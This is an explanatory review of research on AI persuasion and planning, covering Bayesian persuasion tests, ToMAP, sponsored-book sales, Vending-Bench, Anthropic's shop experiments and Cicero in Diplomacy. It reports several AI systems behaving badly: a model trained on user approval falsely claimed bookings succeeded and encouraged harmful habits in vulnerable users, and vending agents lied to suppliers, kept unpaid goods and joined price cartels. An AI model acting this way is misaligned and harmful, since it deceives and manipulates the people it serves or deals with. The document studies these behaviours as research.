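All the receivers were language models, and the choice of receiver had a large effect. The untrained 3-billion-parameter sender moved Mistral 7B by 1.34 points in three rounds, more than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama 3.1 8B. The study's 45 human participants only judged whether the receiver's changes of opinion were reasonable. They approved of the direction of the change 77% of the time after the first round and 85% after the third.

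### Giving the persuader a theory

*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts more of the original theory into conversation. The difficulty was that the theory requires the persuader to commit to a rule. The judge trusts a flag to mean a 50% chance of guilt because the prosecutor has fixed the rule in advance and can't change it after seeing the results. Usually nothing binds a chatbot this way, so the researchers had the persuader describe its own honesty. A car seller might say that if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance they are lying about it and a 20% chance they are being honest.

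If half of all such cars are good and the buyer believes this statement, hearing that the car is good should raise the buyer's confidence from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 56%. But a seller who lies every time could say the same thing. The prosecutor's rule works because something enforces it, such as an institution or a reputation, while the seller's statement works only if the buyer believes it.

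Still, when the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3.1 the probabilities, the payoffs and the disclosure rule, its messages with explicit calculations persuaded model targets in 98% of cases, compared with 56% for messages built on emotional appeals and general principles of game theory. In this condition, the persuader only had to put a finished plan into words. When it had to work out the probabilities and payoffs from the story, the calculations brought almost no advantage (87% against 86%), though a version in everyday language reached 96%.

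To test whether the targets were following the calculation, He and colleagues changed it. A target that had been taught the theory accepted 80% of the time when the arithmetic was correct and 56% when it was wrong but in the same format, so correctness mattered. But the target still accepted 75% of the time when the arithmetic was irrelevant to the decision. The researchers conclude that most of the advantage may have come from the authority that calculations give a message. A human reader similarly compared the calculations to a teacher working through a problem on the blackboard.

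That reader was one of 25 AI researchers who compared messages side by side. They preferred the ones based on Bayesian persuasion 63% of the time. They judged the messages as outsiders, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would have changed their own decisions.

### Giving the persuader a model of its opponent

A more direct way to test whether modelling the target helps is to build a persuader with and without that ability. Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, did this with small models. Their persuader works in three steps:

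1. It lists three objections that the target might have to the claim.
2. A separate small network reads the conversation and estimates how strongly the target agrees with each objection.
3. The persuader receives the objections and estimates, thinks about them and writes its next message.

Reinforcement learning then taught the persuader to use this information. If *S* is the target's agreement, from 0 to 1, the reward for a message that increases it is

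(*S* after − *S* before) / (1 − *S* before)

The reward is 0.25 for raising agreement from 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.5 for raising it from 0.6 to 0.8, because the second increase starts with less room left to improve. The reward counts only the change up to the target's next reply, so the training horizon is a single exchange.

The table shows how far the trained and untrained versions of one persuader, Qwen2.5-3B, moved three target models, in percentage points averaged over three collections of claims. Each side took three turns. Training used only the first target.

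| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Reinforcement learning and opponent model | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |

Compared with reinforcement learning alone, adding the opponent model improved the persuader's result by 4.5 points against the target used in training. It made the persuader slightly worse against Llama. It reversed most of the loss that reinforcement learning had caused against Phi-4, leaving the persuader about where it started. A second persuader, based on Llama 3.2, gained 9.4 points on average from reinforcement learning and another 2.6 from the opponent model. Opponent modelling helped overall, but much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which involved no explicit model of the target.

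The best evidence that the opponent model helped comes from removing part of it. A persuader trained with the list of objections, but without estimates of which ones the target held, scored 11.9 points against Qwen2.5-7B, less than reinforcement learning alone. The list was useful only when combined with those estimates. Replacing the estimates with the target's actual answers raised the score only from 19.2 to 19.4, so the small network's estimates were already good enough.

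The same information helped untrained models little, raising GPT-4o's score from 10.2 to 11.7 and leaving DeepSeek-R1's almost unchanged. Personal data also had only a small benefit in the political experiments, but lack of training can't fully explain that result, because some of those models were trained with such data.

The opponent model helped more in longer conversations. After ten turns each, the full persuader was 10.6 points ahead of the version with reinforcement learning alone, which had stopped making progress after about three turns and tended to repeat itself. Once a persuader has used its obvious arguments, it seems to benefit more from knowing what still bothers the other side.

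Han and colleagues also used people only as judges. Experts read 100 conversations and guessed the target's final opinion in each, and their guesses matched the target's own report 78% of the time. This agreement supports the measurement but doesn't show whether the same persuader would shift a person's opinion further.

ToMAP models the target without searching through possible continuations of the conversation. GDP-Zero, a system from 2023, included such a search. Before each reply, a language model simulated both sides of several continuations, and the system chose the persuasion strategy that seemed to lead to the best results. In a test with human targets, people rated it as more persuasive than ordinary ChatGPT, though the evidence is limited to those ratings.

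### When planning pays

One experiment by He and colleagues shows especially clearly when planning is useful. They varied how much a target would lose by accepting an offer that turned out badly, and counted how often model targets accepted.

| Possible loss, compared with the standard case | Simple appeal | Rhetoric | Bayesian persuasion with calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 98% | 99% | 99% |
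| Half | 80% | 78% | 99% |
| Standard | 15% | 8% | 96% |
| Three times | 12% | 7% | 31% |

When the target had almost nothing to lose, every method worked, so calculating the message from theory gave no advantage. When the potential loss was standard, simple appeals mostly failed while the calculated messages still succeeded. When it was three times as large, even the calculated messages usually failed, as expected with a rational target that has good reason to refuse.

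This suggests that planning helps when the target has something at stake, starts out unwilling and checks what it hears. Persuading the rational bot in MindGames involved a further condition, that some true facts count against the persuader. Without such facts, the persuader would lose nothing by saying more and would not need to plan what to leave out.

Buyers of expensive equipment, regulators and opposing lawyers often meet these conditions. A hospital choosing a scanner, for example, may employ people who know the market, compare rival offers and notice when a supplier avoids a question. Voters reading about tram fares and people deciding whether to give away part of a £1 bonus mostly don't meet them. The human experiments have concentrated on this easier group, so they provide little evidence of how well models would persuade people when planning matters.

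Even a careful human target may not behave like the judge. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, describe several ways in which people depart from Bayes' rule. One is conservative updating, in which a person moves only part of the way from their old belief to the one that the evidence supports:

new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × Bayesian belief

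Here χ is the weight a person keeps on their old belief. With χ = 0.2, a judge who sees a flagged defendant under the prosecutor's best rule puts the probability of guilt at 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 46% instead of 50%, and acquits. The rule that was optimal for a rational judge therefore produces no convictions, while the more cautious rule that flags only 10 innocent people still produces 40. A prosecutor who knew about the judge's conservatism could get about 55 convictions by ensuring that flagged defendants were 55% likely to be guilty.

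So a plan can depend heavily on how the target thinks, and a persuader that doesn't know how the target thinks should leave a margin for error. To study such differences, Cheng and colleagues built a game from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, with language models playing the court. Training small models against several kinds of decision-maker increased their average effect on beliefs by 2.5% to 12%, compared with training against purely Bayesian ones. The improvement held when the target was GPT-5-mini, but again there were no human targets.

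Rhetoric can also account for part of a persuader's success. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) adds framing to Bayesian persuasion, so the sender chooses how to word a message as well as what to disclose. Suppose a prosecutor opens with a stock speech about rising crime, and it makes the judge believe that 40% of defendants are guilty when the true figure is still 30%. The judge will now accept a rule that flags two-thirds of innocent defendants, and convictions rise from 60%, the most that disclosure alone can achieve, to about 77%. A persuader that is good with words may therefore look like a better planner than it is.

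Targets that behave like the judge may also become more common. In experiments by He and colleagues, small models accepted offers readily, while larger ones rejected weak appeals. If people let capable AI agents do more of their buying, a seller's chatbot will more often face a buyer that compares probabilities and losses. It is unclear how often this already happens.

### Beyond the stated problem

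Reasoning models seem able to do the prosecutor's kind of calculation when someone writes the problem out for them. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 62 persuasion and bargaining problems with known solutions, in scenarios such as grading students, selling products and splitting coins. Across all the problems, the correlation between a model's answers and the theoretical solutions was 0.89 for o3 and 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1. It was between 0.28 and 0.49 for the three chat models without reasoning training.

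Some of these problems are standard examples in economics, so they may have been in the models' training data. But changing the scenario while keeping the mathematics the same should have made simple recall harder, and the gap between reasoning and chat models is large. The results are reasonable evidence that o3 can work out what a rational receiver will do and choose accordingly.

The same model, o3, did no better than chance in MindGames when it had to discover what the bot knew and valued. The stated problems provide the possible facts, the target's beliefs and the payoffs. A salesman has to find such things out himself, for example by noticing that the customer is really worried about the delivery date, before he can decide what to reveal. Solving a stated problem therefore shows that a model can compute a strategy from given information, but not that it can discover that information,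 which o3 failed to do in MindGames.

The problem as stated also usually ends with the verdict. A judge who sees the same prosecutor every month has more options, such as threatening to acquit everyone until the investigations flag fewer innocent people. Carrying out the threat would leave the judge wrong about 30 people in 100, as before, but the prosecutor would lose all 60 convictions. Lin and colleagues treat such repeated dealings as a negotiation over the disclosure rule, and note that finding the best long-term strategy is computationally far harder than solving the one-off case.

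In a repeated game, o3 played both sides. When one side always proposed the rule, it ended up with 0.66 of a possible 0.67. When the two sides took turns, the side whose proposal succeeded averaged 0.49. o3 was instructed to act as a rational, self-interested player and was told that the game would continue, so it didn't have to infer that the future mattered. A model that recommends the 60-conviction rule solves the textbook problem correctly, but this may be bad advice for a prosecutor who will be back before the same judge next month.

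## Selling and other simple goals

A shop counts a sale when the customer pays, a website counts a click when it happens, and a charity counts a donation when the money arrives. Later events don't change these counts, so a model can succeed at such goals without reasoning about downstream consequences. That reasoning could still help, for instance with a buyer who asks about refunds before paying, and the best sellers may do it. But a model can also become good at selling in a simpler way, by training on a large number of short conversations.

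### Barnes's argument

AI researcher Beth Barnes argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), a post based heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas, that AI could become very persuasive several years before it learned to plan strategically over long horizons. She reasoned partly that a persuasive conversation takes only minutes or hours. Even if training scored the model on the target's opinion a few days later, persuasion would be much easier to learn than acting in the world for months or years. Models can also imitate skilled human persuaders, and developers can collect feedback cheaply by testing advertisements or paying people to chat and then report their opinions.

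Barnes estimates how much feedback a developer could buy. At $20 an hour, $100 million pays for 5 million hours, or 30 million ten-minute chats. If each training example were instead a year of running a real business around the clock, the same hours would cover only about 570 examples, and the developer would have to wait a year for the first.

She also guesses that persuading most people depends largely on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish, and a show of empathy and shared identity. Models should learn these more easily than long, carefully consistent argument.

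Barnes gave rough probabilities that each of three kinds of persuasive AI would become possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before long-horizon strategic planning.

| Kind of AI | What it would achieve with about half of people | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | They trust it above other sources for at least a few days, despite a warning that it may be lying | 15% |
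| Companion | After some months they are attached to it, and it sways their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They turn to it for advice, think it more reliable than their friends, and let it filter their information | 30% |

She called these "very made-up numbers". All three are well below one half, so she thought such a gap was plausible but didn't expect it.

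Barnes also doubted the feedback, because what people say right after a conversation may not be what they believe, and data on lasting changes that affect how they act is harder to collect. Later experiments support both points. The persuaders that changed attitudes most did not reliably win the most petition signatures, and most of AI's effect on political opinions had faded after ten months. However, Barnes points out that a persuader doesn't need to change someone permanently in one conversation if the person comes to trust it and returns before the effect wears off. A company could train a model to bring people back by rewarding return visits, even if the model never plans for them.

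The argument is about which skill is easier to train. It gives a good reason to think that a model can persuade without planning far ahead. It is much weaker evidence about whether a particular persuasive model can plan, because developers may also have trained that model on long tasks.

### Selection without foresight

Companies were improving sales messages by testing them long before language models existed. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a message to randomly chosen visitors and keeps the version that sells more.

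Suppose, as an invented example, that an online shop greets visitors with one of two messages. Message A sells to 4% of the people who see it and message B to 5%. On the first day, half the visitors see each. Every day after that, the shop divides its visitors between the messages in proportion to the previous day's sales. If we ignore luck, the ratio of B's visitors to A's grows by a factor of 5/4 each day, so after *n* adjustments

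B's share of visitors = 1.25^*n* / (1 + 1.25^*n*)

After ten adjustments, B greets 90% of visitors, and after twenty it greets 99%.

Suppose B includes the words "only a few left." The shop kept B because it had sold more, and would have kept it even if someone had typed those words by accident. B's success therefore doesn't show that its writer understood how much shoppers hate to miss out, though the writer may have. Similarly, a moth's wings can look designed to fool birds, although they came about because birds ate the moths that were easier to see.

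Reinforcement learning on sales works similarly. The variants are the model's own replies, and training reinforces the successful ones without needing an explanation of why they worked. Unlike choosing among drafts in the political experiments, this training changes the model, which may then write skilful sales talk on its first attempt.

Selection depends only on what the score measures. If message B is false, and half the people who buy after seeing it return their purchases the following week, the shop in the example will still show it to nearly everyone.

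### Training a model on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed in simulation how this can produce manipulation. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model with safety training, and repeated three steps:

1. The model answered simulated users, played by other language models, in conversations of one or two exchanges.
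2. The simulated users gave its answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
3. Training made answers like the approved ones more likely and answers like the others less likely.

In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to disapprove when the model admitted the error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in bad weather. A real traveller who was told the booking had succeeded would give positive feedback long before discovering at the airport that it hadn't.

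The training procedure found these tactics by random sampling, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Nobody instructed the model to deceive anyone, and the procedure did not require it to predict what would happen to the traveller.

The model also learned to target vulnerable users. In a therapy setting, only some users approved of replies that encouraged their harmful habits. Even when these were 2% of all users, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else ordinary advice. Associative theory of mind was enough for this seemingly sophisticated behavior, because the researchers had another model write each user's background, with hints that the vulnerable users were gullible or overdependent on their chatbot therapist. The trained model only had to learn a link between such hints and approval.

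A third setting resembles planning more closely. The user was unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the chatbot's later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the dangers, which made users more likely to go ahead. This looks like a two-step plan, with no loss at first and a better rating later. But the training score covered both steps, so training could produce the tactic without any planning by the model. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

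They also gave trained models a private space to reason before answering. Some of that reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more noticeably, it tended to justify whatever the training had rewarded. This is weak evidence about how the models chose their answers, since written reasoning can leave out what drives a reply. Still, it fits a model that first learned a manipulative habit and then came up with reasons for it.

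The users' approval was artificial, with weaknesses the researchers had built in, so the experiment can't show how often real users would reward such behaviour. It does show that when a model has been trained on a score that a manipulative tactic raises, its use of that tactic is poor evidence of a plan, even if the tactic is aimed at a particular kind of person.

### Steering shoppers to sponsored books

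In January and February 2026, researchers at Princeton University ran the sales experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* with 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a shopper choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

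| How shoppers met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

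Moving shoppers from a search page to a chat made no clear difference to the share of sponsored choices. That share more than doubled when the model was told to persuade, and warning shoppers did not significantly reduce it. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a shopper named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Shoppers who noticed no bias scored zero.

The model's task was fairly easy. A search tool picked the five books that best matched the shopper's request, and one of them was sponsored. The model then had to make that book sound better than the other four. It used superlatives and emotional language for nearly every sponsored book, and wrote about 67 more words on the sponsored book than on the others. It also added caveats about the unsponsored books or described them flatly.

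Caveats about the other books were the best predictor that a shopper would choose the sponsored book, followed by flat descriptions of the others and then by tailoring the description to the shopper. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so the researchers don't treat these links as proof that the tactics caused the sales. Tailoring a description requires using some of what the shopper has said, but none of the three tactics requires a plan that runs over several messages.

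After the sale, each shopper could keep the chosen book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups, so people whom a model had steered valued their books about as much as people who had used the search page. This may be because the search tool had already limited the choice to five books that suited the request, so a shopper who took the sponsored one usually got something they might have liked anyway. That explanation is simpler than supposing that the models had thought about customer satisfaction.

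The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In the three groups with a persuading chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, roughly one in seven of those who had wanted it. In the search group, it fell by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. A seller that cared about the next purchase would have to weigh this loss of goodwill against the extra sales. The experiment covered a single shopping session, and a model that ignored the risk scored just as well.

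The five models did not differ significantly in how often they sold the sponsored book. If models that differ in other abilities sell about equally well, sales rates are little help in telling which of them can plan.

### When refunds count

Some invented figures can illustrate the difference between a sale and a good sale. Suppose the company discussed earlier, which sells yearly subscriptions to a photo-editing program, tries two sellers, either people or models. A subscription costs $100, and each refund costs the company that $100 plus $20 in handling.

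| Out of 100 conversations | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 30 | 20 |
| Money from sales | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Refunds | 15 | 2 |
| Cost of refunds | $1,800 | $240 |
| Money left | $1,200 | $1,760 |

On conversion rate, the share of conversations that end in a sale, A wins by 30% to 20%. B leaves the company with $560 more. In general, the money left per conversation is

*c* × [*p* − *r* × (*p* + *h*)]

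where *c* is the conversion rate, *p* the price, *r* the share of buyers who want a refund and *h* the handling cost. For A this is 0.3 × (100 − 0.5 × 120) = $12, and for B it is 0.2 × (100 − 0.1 × 120) = $17.60. If only 10 of A's 30 buyers had wanted their money back, A would have come out ahead with $1,800. Which seller is better therefore depends on *r*, and a conversion score doesn't contain *r* at all.

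A company that trains on conversions will get a model like A. It can get one like B by waiting until the refund period is over and scoring each conversation by the money left after refunds. This longer horizon slows learning because the company can't revise its seller as often. The shop with two greetings could make ten adjustments in ten days, but if it had to wait out a 30-day refund period each time, ten adjustments would take about ten months. The company would still get plenty of examples, because many conversations can run at once.

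So even a low refund rate doesn't show that a model foresees refunds. Model B may steer customers who mention weddings to the free trial only because it has learned that such customers often ask for refunds. Or it may work out that a customer with one album to finish won't need the program in March.

The company could find out which by introducing a monthly plan that suits the wedding customer. A seller that reasons about consequences should start recommending the plan as soon as it sees the new price list. One that relies on the old pattern would keep turning these customers away until training on new results corrected it.

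### A simulated year in business

Small business owners face changes like this all the time, and each decision about stock or prices affects what the business can do later. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It looks for suppliers on the web, bargains with them by email, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and a trusted supplier may close. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the final bank balance.

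Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports the three new models' average balances and describes how they behaved.

| Model | Average balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels when competing with other models |
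| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

All five models made money, and newer models have improved quickly. Grok 4.3 had ended its year with only $35. But *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. The best model earned about a quarter of that. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018, or about 13%, even though it clearly beat professional canvassers at raising money for charity, collecting more than three times as much. The vending comparison is less solid because the $63,000 is only an estimate, while the canvassers were real people.

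A lack of persuasive skill probably doesn't explain the shortfall. Andon Labs lists price, season, weather and the day of the week among the things that determine how much customers buy, so the model does little selling by conversation, but it does have to persuade suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus 5.5 then falsely told a rival supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the rival matched that price. Opus 5.5 still had the lowest average balance in the table, while GPT-6 Astra, which didn't lie, earned the most. This shows that a model can win a negotiation and still have a mediocre year, but not that lying costs money, since the two models differ in many other ways.

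Good prices do matter, and Andon Labs reports that the top models get them by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. The top models also keep working at a steady rate all year, which earlier models often could not do. *Vending-Bench* (2025), the original version, describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unable to stock its machine. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, announced by email that the business had closed, and later complained of unauthorised fees. Its emails were fluent and forceful, but the model had lost track of the fact that its business was still open.

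Refusing a refund may be the right decision in this simulation, even though it looks short-sighted. A real customer might stop buying or tell colleagues, but Andon Labs doesn't list customers' memory of bad treatment among the influences on sales. Scoring also stops after a year. A model that refuses refunds may be planning well for the simulation, or it may never have considered the customer's reaction.

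Broken agreements are just as hard to interpret. In a version of the test where models run competing machines, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). The model may have suggested the minimum as a ploy to keep its rivals' prices high, or it may have changed its own prices later without regard to the deal.

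*AutoVend* (2026) compares the models with a simple program instead of an estimated human. Its agents manage a network of vending machines supplied from a shared warehouse, and every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five language models did worse than a program that follows fixed rules for controlling stock. The program can't persuade anyone, so the four models probably didn't lose for lack of persuasive skill. It also doesn't think ahead during the test, since the people who wrote its rules did that beforehand.

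### Real shops

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop for staff in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model had no trouble finding customers, who asked for all sorts of things, including tungsten cubes, but it sold many of the cubes for less than they had cost.

According to Anthropic, the model did badly partly because customers persuaded it to give them discount codes and even a free tungsten cube. When someone pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense in a shop where 99% of customers were staff, the model agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

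Some of the model's mistakes were not failures of foresight. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the model only promised to keep the request in mind. It could have recognized the good deal by comparing the two prices. The returning discounts are a clearer failure of foresight, because a shopkeeper who thought about next week would expect one discount to bring ten more requests.

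Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as the shopkeeper's manager, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full price of an item. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

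A checklist helped more than the manager did. Anthropic told the shopkeeper to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waiting times. People again supplied some of the foresight, because they knew that hasty promises would cause trouble later and wrote a procedure to prevent them. Staff could still talk the models into bad ideas, and both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until someone told them that American law forbids it.

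Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to treat customers as a friend would. If so, the problems may partly reflect the models' inclinations, and a model might grant a discount even if it can foresee the cost. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, has noted that more ruthless models earned more in the company's tests, according to the German trade report *KI-Agentin Luna* (etailment, 2026).

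Since April 2026, Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models, has managed a shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs, with human employees and a starting budget of $100,000. After about five months, the shop had taken in around $20,000, and just over $60,000 of the budget remained. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna had also written an attendance policy for the staff and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna recommended dismissal, and it did so only after the lab prompted it to look for its own rules.

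Many new shops lose money in their first months, and this one pays $7,500 a month in rent, so the losses alone prove little about Luna. The forgotten policy is better evidence, because a manager who can't remember a rule for a few months will struggle with any plan that takes as long. Together with models' success in short conversations, it fits the order Barnes thought possible, in which persuasion comes before long-horizon planning. This evidence doesn't settle her forecasts, because she set a much higher standard for persuasion than moving an opinion by a few points or selling an e-book.

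Selling itself may be the weak point in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, another Andon Labs test, in which models think up online businesses and run them for real customers. A running tally lists 15 businesses, including one that prints funeral programmes and one that offers next-day translations. Together they had made 12 sales, but ten had sold nothing, and all 15 were losing money. The tally doesn't include visitor numbers, so a business with no sales may have failed to persuade its visitors, or it may have offered something nobody was looking for.

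## Strategic skill and persuasion in games and longer tasks

If strategic reasoning and persuasion go together, systems that plan well should also persuade well. Games are a convenient way to test this because they have fixed rules and a clear winner. A system that planned well but persuaded badly would be evidence against the claim that the two abilities rise together, but persuasion could still require planning along with other abilities.

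### Diplomacy and Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players run the European powers on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and whoever controls more than half of them wins. In each turn the players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. One player's units can support another's attack, so much of the talk is about who will support whom. No agreement is binding, and players learn whether a partner kept a promise only after everybody has moved.

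In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, introduced Cicero, a program they had built at Meta. It joins a planning engine to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which they had trained on messages from about 40,000 human games. Cicero works in five steps:

1. The engine predicts every other player's orders from the board and from Cicero's conversations.
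2. It chooses Cicero's best orders against those predictions.
3. It considers what the player Cicero is talking to might plausibly do, and picks the option that would help Cicero most.
4. The language model writes a message that fits both sets of orders, such as a request for support in taking Bulgaria.
5. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or give too much away.

The engine repeats its planning whenever Cicero sends or receives a message. In its predictions, it assumes that people act partly from habit and partly from self-interest. If *h* is how often human players make a certain move after a similar conversation, and *v* is what the move is worth to the player, the predicted chance of the move is roughly proportional to

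*h* × e^(*v*/λ)

where a larger λ gives habit more weight. Suppose England has promised to withdraw, and people who make that promise withdraw 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time. If attacking is worth one point more to England, the predicted chance of an attack is about 40% when λ is 1 and 65% when λ is 0.5. A promise therefore changes Cicero's plans, but less so when the other player would gain by breaking it.

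The engine, not the language model, models the target in this way. In one game, Cicero played France and offered England a truce. After a friendly reply, it predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat, and it pulled back its own forces. After a hostile reply, it predicted about a 90% chance of an attack and kept its armies on the coast.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who weren't told that a program was taking part. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. But Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that its planning accounted only for how a message would affect the current turn, not the relationship later in the game. They also had little control over whether it asked questions or revealed information strategically, so its plans included neither.

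### Did Cicero win by talking?

A program can play Diplomacy well without talking. Meta also built Diplodocus, which plays a version of the game that forbids messages. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an expert player recalls that Diplodocus moved into his home territory early on and still finished in an extremely strong position, even though players would normally treat such a move as an act of war.

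In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 new games between Cicero and people to find out how much talk had contributed to Cicero's success. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero won 20 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally skilled. Comparing players of the same power also shows Cicero's strength. As Austria, it finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres and people with 1.0, although the two did about equally well as Italy.

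The researchers scored persuasion separately. Before each round of talks, human players entered their planned orders, and Cicero's engine supplied Cicero's. An attempt at persuasion succeeded if the target then made a move that the persuader had suggested and the target hadn't originally planned. People and Cicero each attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages.

| Persuader | Target | Attempts that succeeded |
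|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 21.1% |
| Cicero | Human | 10.9% |
| Human | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

Cicero won most of the games, but its attempts to persuade people succeeded only about half as often as human players' attempts did. Moore and colleagues found roughly the reverse in MindGames, where o3 persuaded people despite failing the test of planning theory of mind.

However, Cicero's low success rate may partly reflect distrust of machines, which could lead players to reject sensible proposals. Players knew that programs were taking part, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which players were Cicero. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people, even though Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did.

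The software that detected persuasion missed about 28% of the cases in a sample, and about 19% of the cases it reported were wrong. It looked back only one message, so it could miss an alliance that took a long conversation to build. Good human players rely on such alliances, so their real lead may have been larger.

In another experiment, Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play 180 games against each other. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages. Some wrote normally, some could send only messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. Copies sending the best kind of message gained just 0.2 more supply centres than those sending random ones, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, copies playing France gained 2.8 more centres than those playing Russia.

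These results suggest that Cicero won mainly through tactics. The games between copies are weaker evidence for this than the games with people, because identical programs may predict each other well enough without exchanging messages. Cicero's language model was small even for 2022, so a system with the same engine and a current language model might be far more persuasive.

Among people playing Diplomacy, negotiation is only weakly associated with success. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight negotiation tactics in human games. Every tactic was associated with gaining supply centres in the same game year, but the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.24. The strongest was for discussing concrete moves, ahead of building rapport or giving compliments. Even that correlation accounts for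 less than 6% of the variation in gains, and players who are doing well may just have more to talk about.

### Language models playing Diplomacy

Today's language models can play Diplomacy without a separate planning engine. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model they tested play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. A model's score combined how long it survived, how many supply centres it held and how early it won. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2 and Kimi K2 40.6, while the much smaller Gemma 3 12B averaged 29.4.

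In a separate persuasion test, each model played Turkey in a position where every other player regarded it as an enemy. It had one round of talks to improve those relationships, using a method the researchers assigned. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive. Lies and apologies worked better than reason or appeals to fairness. A fake administrator's command telling the target to obey shifted relationships more than twice as far as the best ordinary method.

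All the targets in this test were copies of Mistral Small, which may be unusually easy to persuade, but the test does measure persuasion separately from game play. Duffy and colleagues don't report whether the best persuaders also get the highest game scores, which would be the next thing to check.

The researchers also looked at whether good relationships help a player win. o3 stayed on friendly terms with other players even as its army grew, yet it finished only 0.65 points ahead of the more aggressive Kimi K2. When the researchers switched off all messages, o3's lead grew to 3.1 points. They suggest that o3's friendships may have made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. The 0.65-point lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.79), while the 3.1-point lead was statistically significant (p = 0.021). However, a rough calculation from these values shows that the increase in o3's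 lead could easily be due to chance too.

*SPIN-Bench* (2025) found a similar pattern with an earlier reasoning model, o1, which gave fewer orders and finished with far fewer supply centres when it could negotiate. DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant decline. Negotiating can apparently distract a good planner, but doesn't always.

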